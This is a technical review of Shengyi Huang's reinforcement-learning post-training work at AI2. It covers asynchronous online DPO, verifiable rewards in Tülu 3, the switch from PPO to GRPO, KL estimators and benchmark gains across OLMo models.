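In a large-scale experiment, Huang's team trained a chatbot from Llama 3.1 8B with online DPO. The synchronous and asynchronous runs each used eight GPUs, one for generation and seven for training. GPT-4o compared the chatbots' answers with human-written ones. In a second test, the team trained a 1B model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and rewarded it only when its final answer was correct.

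| Task | Score, synchronous | Score, asynchronous | Time, synchronous | Time, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B chatbot (win rate) | 57.2% | 57.2% | 230 (no unit given) | 142 (no unit given) |
| GSM8K (accuracy) | 52.2% | 52.6% | 218 minutes | 129 minutes |

Before online training, the chatbot's win rate was 31.8% and the math model's accuracy was 40.3%. Asynchronous training therefore improved both models at least as much as synchronous training did.

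Noukhovitch and colleagues describe the chatbot run as 38% faster and the math run as 68% faster, but the first figure is a reduction in time and the second is an increase in speed. The chatbot run took 38% less time (1.62 times the speed), and the math run took 41% less (1.69 times the speed). The savings are therefore nearly equal, which weakens the team's suggestion that asynchronous training may suit reasoning tasks even better than chat. The chatbot estimate is also more modest than the one in an earlier abstract, *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning*, where the 8B chatbot was reported to train in half the time.

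The time saved also depends on the system used for comparison. In the synchronous chatbot run, seven GPUs sat idle while one generated text, and the team acknowledges that existing synchronous libraries would probably outperform its own setup. In the summarization experiments, the asynchronous run with a 2.8B model was 25% faster, but some of the gain came from vLLM, a faster program that only that run used.

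Even in the asynchronous runs, training the 2.8B model took twice as long as generating responses, so the generating GPU was idle half the time. The team used the spare time to generate four responses per prompt instead of two, and trained only on the best and the worst. This made the reward gap between the two training responses about twice as large, and the policy reached the same win rate in half as many steps. Training was 2.5 times as fast as in the synchronous version, but the policy moved further from the SFT model.

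### Where asynchronous GRPO runs into trouble

Asynchronous training is now standard for large runs, according to Hugging Face's 2026 survey, mainly because reasoning models write long responses. On a single H100 GPU, a 7B model needs about 3 minutes to generate 512 responses of 2,000 tokens each. A 32B model writing 32,000 tokens per response needs about 3.7 hours. If generation and training didn't overlap, the training GPUs would be idle during that time.

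These long responses are a particular problem for GRPO, which, like RLOO, compares responses to the same prompt. GRPO can't compute an advantage until every response in the group is finished, and one may run to 32,000 tokens while another stops at 1,000. Because GRPO has no value model, it also needs groups of about 8 to 32 responses for a steady baseline. Hugging Face expects this to make the policy change faster between weight transfers, so responses would go out of date sooner, especially in libraries that send new weights to the generating GPUs only after one or more full training steps.

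Developers have three main ways to deal with stale responses, and each has a drawback. They can throw old responses away, which wastes the compute used to generate them. They can limit how many batches wait in the queue, which keeps generation from running as far ahead of training. Or they can reweight old responses by the probability ratio, which makes the updates noisier.

Hugging Face's argument is about how these systems work and doesn't establish how old GRPO's data can be before the model gets worse. Tests by Noukhovitch and colleagues give some reason to worry, because GRPO clips the same kind of probability ratio as PPO, and PPO performed badly on old data. Yet AI2 allows much older data than Huang's paper did. Its open-instruct library, which adopted the paper's one-step method, still defaults to one step of delay, but the survey lists eight steps for production runs.

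## What changed when Huang moved to verifiable rewards at AI2?

At AI2, Huang and colleagues began running DPO and online RL in sequence instead of treating them as alternatives. They first used DPO to teach the model general preferences, then finished with online RL on math problems and precise instructions, where a program could check the answer. In February 2025 the team also began replacing PPO with GRPO, which needs no value model.

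### How verifiable rewards work

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Tülu 3*, a paper on turning Meta's Llama 3.1 models into assistants with open data and code. They called it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It keeps the RLHF objective, but a program supplies the reward:

R = v − β·KL, where v is 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one

PPO then trains the policy to maximize R. The team used β = 0.05 for its final 8B model.

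The training set had about 30,000 prompts. Half were math problems from GSM8K and MATH, a collection of competition problems. For these, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one, so bad reasoning that ends in the right answer still earns the full reward. The other half contained instructions such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and each type of instruction had its own checking function. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that others had already used right-or-wrong rewards for math alone. They added instruction following and made the method one stage in training a general assistant.

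AI2 still needed a reward model, because PPO's value model worked best when it started as a copy of one. But adding the reward model's scores to the verified reward made the results noisier and lowered GSM8K scores. Overoptimization also remained a problem. When the team lowered β and the policy moved further from its starting point, its average score across all benchmarks usually fell.

The paper credits Huang with work on SFT, preference tuning, RL and evaluation. Its contributor lists are supposed to be alphabetical, but the RL list starts with Huang and ends with Faeze Brahman, so Huang may have led the RL work.

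### Why DPO stayed in the recipe

Tülu 3 was trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The DPO stage was offline and used about 271,000 preference pairs for the 8B model. Most responses in these pairs came from other models, but some came from the team's own SFT model, and including those improved the results.

The team tested whether PPO could replace DPO by training a reward model on one of its preference datasets and running PPO on the same prompts. PPO scored slightly below DPO on average and used about 14 times the compute, taking about 28 hours on two servers while DPO took about four hours on one. The team trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and Lambert and colleagues say more tuning could have improved PPO. They chose DPO because it needed less compute, and kept PPO mainly for verifiable rewards.

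Online DPO also gave the AI2 team poor results. Starting from a Tülu 3 DPO model, they used a reward model to rank pairs of newly generated responses to math problems. GSM8K scores barely changed and MATH scores fell. Online DPO did raise math scores for Lanchantin and colleagues, who used a program to check the answers. AI2's use of a reward model may explain the difference, though the team did not test this.

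A model trained with DPO was also a better starting point for RLVR than an SFT model. The SFT model could reach the same training reward on GSM8K, but it moved further from its starting point to do so, and the stronger starting model usually did better on test problems.

RLVR raised the 8B model's GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6 and its MATH score from 42.0 to 43.7. Its score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, rose from 81.1 to 82.4. The team chose its final checkpoint partly by these scores, so they may be slightly inflated. But the model's score also rose from 33.0 to 35.4 on DeepMind Mathematics, which the team had held back during development. The 70B model gained less, and its GSM8K score stayed at 93.5. For the 8B model, the RL run took 65 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 10 hours for DPO.

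### Scaling to 405 billion parameters

In January 2025 the team announced a 405B version of Tülu 3, trained on 256 GPUs. According to AI2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025), each RL iteration took about 550 seconds to generate responses on 16 GPUs, 25 seconds to transfer the new weights, and 1,500 seconds to train on the other 240. To save compute, the team used a value model with only 8 billion parameters. AI2 suggested using GRPO in the future to remove the need for a value model.

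The system was asynchronous, so generation should have overlapped with training and cut each iteration from 2,075 seconds to about 1,525. But Lambert and colleagues report that the run took 46 hours for 75 training steps, or about 2,200 seconds per step. The overlap may have saved little time, although restarts after hardware failures could also explain the difference.

The 405B model's RLVR training used only MATH problems, because its GSM8K score was already high and instruction-following data had not helped much in early runs. RLVR raised its MATH score from 59.9 to 67.3, and the team ran out of compute before the score leveled off. AI2 concluded that RLVR improves MATH scores more in larger models, but the evidence is weak because the smaller models trained on a mixture of tasks. DPO had also lowered the 405B model's MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, so almost half of RLVR's gain only made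 up for that loss.

### When the same recipe gave worse models

OLMo 2 is AI2's family of models, for which it also releases the pretraining data. In a thread of January 6, 2025, Huang wrote that the team had to retrain the 13B version because of a faulty tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. When the team reran the same recipe, it got worse models after each stage of SFT, DPO and RLVR. Huang wrote that modern training feels "result-reproducible" but not "process-reproducible", meaning that a team can reach a similar score again, but not necessarily by repeating the same steps.

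More tuning helped, but the GSM8K and MATH scores stayed low, a problem the 7B model did not have. Huang therefore continued with a second RLVR run on GSM8K alone and a third on MATH alone. The OLMo team reports in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) that the final model scored 87.4 on GSM8K and 39.2 on MATH, up from 82.3 and 35.2 after DPO. Huang recalled using a higher β to control the KL in the extra runs, but the paper lists a lower β for the GSM8K run (0.03) than for the other two (0.1).

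Results were more encouraging on OLMoE, a small model that uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Huang wrote in February that RLVR had improved its GSM8K score by almost 10 points and that the scores "kept going up". For the released model, AI2's *OLMoE 1B 7B 0125 Instruct* gives a smaller gain of 7.8 points, from 64.6 to 72.4. The average over all benchmarks rose by only 0.6, and one coding score fell by 3.2.

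### Replacing PPO with GRPO

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024. Like RLOO, it compares responses to the same prompt. The advantage of each response is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

For rewards of 1, 2, 5 and 8, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2.74, so the advantages are −1.10, −0.73, 0.37 and 1.46. Within one group, these differ from RLOO's advantages only in scale, but across prompts, dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to groups whose rewards are close together.

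With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO gives a correct response more weight the rarer correct responses are. If one response in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26. If eight are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every response has the same reward and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The size of the reward cancels out, so giving 1 point for a correct answer produces the same advantages as giving 10.

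On February 12, 2025, Huang announced Tülu 3.1, an 8B model that started from the same DPO model as Tülu 3 but used GRPO in the final training stage. The figures below come from AI2's *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3.1-8B* model card and the Tülu 3 paper.

| | Tülu 3 8B (PPO) | Tülu 3.1 8B (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 43.7 | 47.8 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 90.0 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 81.2 |
| Average of all benchmarks | 64.8 | 66.3 |
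| Responses generated in training | up to 100,000 | 1,474,560 |
| Responses per prompt | 1 | 16 |
| β | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Hamish Ivison, a colleague on the project, shared the news with the comment "GRPO makes everything better" (Ivison's feed, 2025), though the safety score did not improve. Huang wrote more cautiously that part of the gain probably came from training for longer. The GRPO run generated about 15 times as many responses as the PPO run, although both went through the prompts about three times. AI2 had also done more tuning. Some of the PPO runs for the original Tülu 3 had reached 89.4 on GSM8K, but the team did not choose them because they did worse on other measures.

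Huang then ran PPO and GRPO on the same MATH data with almost identical settings. GRPO still scored higher, while PPO scored close to the original Tülu 3. This is the best evidence in the threads that the algorithm itself made a difference, but it covers one dataset and one model, and settings that suit GRPO may not suit PPO.

### Three ways to estimate KL

PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it directly to the loss. In both cases, the code estimates KL from the tokens that the policy happened to generate. Huang compared three estimators on January 31, 2025, because DeepSeek had chosen the third, which comes from John Schulman, one of PPO's inventors. Here r is not a reward but the probability of a token under the frozen starting model, divided by its probability under the policy:

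| Estimator | Value at log r = 1 | Value at log r = −1 | Slope at log r = 1 | Slope at log r = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 = −log r | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k2 = ½(log r)² | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| k3 = r − 1 − log r | 0.72 | 0.37 | −1.72 | 0.63 |

The slope is how fast the estimate rises as the policy gives the token a higher log-probability.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the starting model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The true KL is 0.51. For the first token, k1 is −0.59 and k3 is 0.21. For the second, k1 is 1.61 and k3 is 0.81. Both average to the true KL, but k3 varies less and can't be negative. The average of k2 is 0.73, which is too high.

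Huang found k3 much more numerically stable when it was part of the loss, and k2 seemed to work too. Their slopes help explain this. The slope of k1 is always 1, so minimizing it lowers the probability of every token the policy generates, including those it already makes too rare. Averaged over the policy's own tokens, these effects cancel out, so k1 adds noise without any real penalty. The slope of k2 is −log r, which on average gives exactly the gradient of the KL in the RLHF objective. The slope of k3 is 1 − r, which is almost the same as k2's when the two models are close, but on average gives the gradient of the KL in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the policy. GRPO with k3 therefore still pulls the policy back toward the starting model, but with a somewhat different penalty than the original objective.

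PPO treats the penalty as part of the reward and doesn't use its slope, so k1 works well there. When Huang tried k3 in PPO's reward, training became unstable. Huang did not explain why, but k3 grows exponentially when the policy generates a token that is far more likely under the starting model than under the policy. At log r = 5, k3 is about 142. With β = 0.05, that one token would lower the reward by about 7 points, most of the reward for a correct answer, whereas k1 would raise it by 0.25.

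### What each stage added

AI2 used GRPO again for OLMo 2 32B in March 2025 and OLMo 2 1B in May. The 1B model had two RL runs, first on the full mixture and then on MATH. The table shows average scores after each stage and how much RLVR changed two individual scores. The OLMoE run probably used PPO, since AI2 released a reward model with it.

| Model | RL method | Average after SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | GSM8K change from RLVR | Safety change from RLVR |
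|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | PPO | 60.4 | 64.4 | 64.8 | +3.3 | −1.7 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | GRPO | 60.4 | 64.4 | 66.3 | +5.7 | −6.0 |
| Tülu 3 70B | PPO | 72.6 | 75.9 | 76.0 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Tülu 3 405B | PPO | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| OLMoE | PPO (probably) | 41.8 | 45.1 | 45.6 | +7.8 | −1.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B | GRPO | 36.9 | 40.6 | 42.7 | +9.3 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | PPO | 51.4 | 55.9 | 56.5 | +2.5 | −0.4 |
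| OLMo 2 13B | PPO | 56.6 | 62.0 | 63.4 | +5.1 | −0.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | GRPO | 61.7 | 68.8 | 68.8 | +1.9 | −6.0 |

DPO added at least 2.1 points to every average, and RLVR added at most 2.1. This comparison slightly disfavors RLVR, which targeted only three of the 10 to 12 benchmarks. Still, most of the improvement after SFT came from DPO, which is offline and takes less compute.

Safety scores fell during RLVR in eight of the nine rows, and the three GRPO runs lost the most. For OLMo 2 32B, the loss canceled out gains in math and instruction following, so the average did not change. These scores mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and nothing in the RLVR data rewarded refusing. DPO had already lowered safety scores in every case before RL began. The GRPO runs also differed from the PPO runs in length and other settings, so GRPO itself may not have caused their larger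 losses.

The 1B model scored 70.1 on IFEval, while Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 44.2, according to AI2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct*. Huang looked into the gap and found that the AI2 model was good at following rules like writing without a comma. The model already scored 67.1 after DPO, so most of the lead came before RL.

AI2's training data also used the same kinds of rules as IFEval. Lambert and colleagues had written 52 new kinds of rules to test how well this skill transfers. Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4 on IFEval but 24.3 on the new rules, and other companies' models showed a similar drop. So a high IFEval score partly reflects practice on the same kinds of rules, and the AI2 model's 26-point lead probably overstates how much better it follows instructions in general.

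### Olmo 3

AI2 released its next family, Olmo 3, in late 2025, focusing on models that reason at length before they answer. A 2026 review of training recipes in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes Olmo 3 as "a reasoning update to the Tülu 3 recipe", which suggests that DPO still came between SFT and RL.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists Huang among its many authors, though not in the first group of names. Huang's contribution included work on checking code, which Tülu 3's RLVR stage had left out. In *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, a former coworker describes building 187,000 programming problems, each with a Python solution and test cases, for SFT or RL. Huang and the coworker worked together on the system that ran solutions against the tests.

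Code is harder to verify than arithmetic because the tests can be wrong. The coworker kept a problem if its solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests it failed, assuming they were faulty. Some of the deleted tests may have been correct, in which case this rule removed valid checks and kept flawed solutions.
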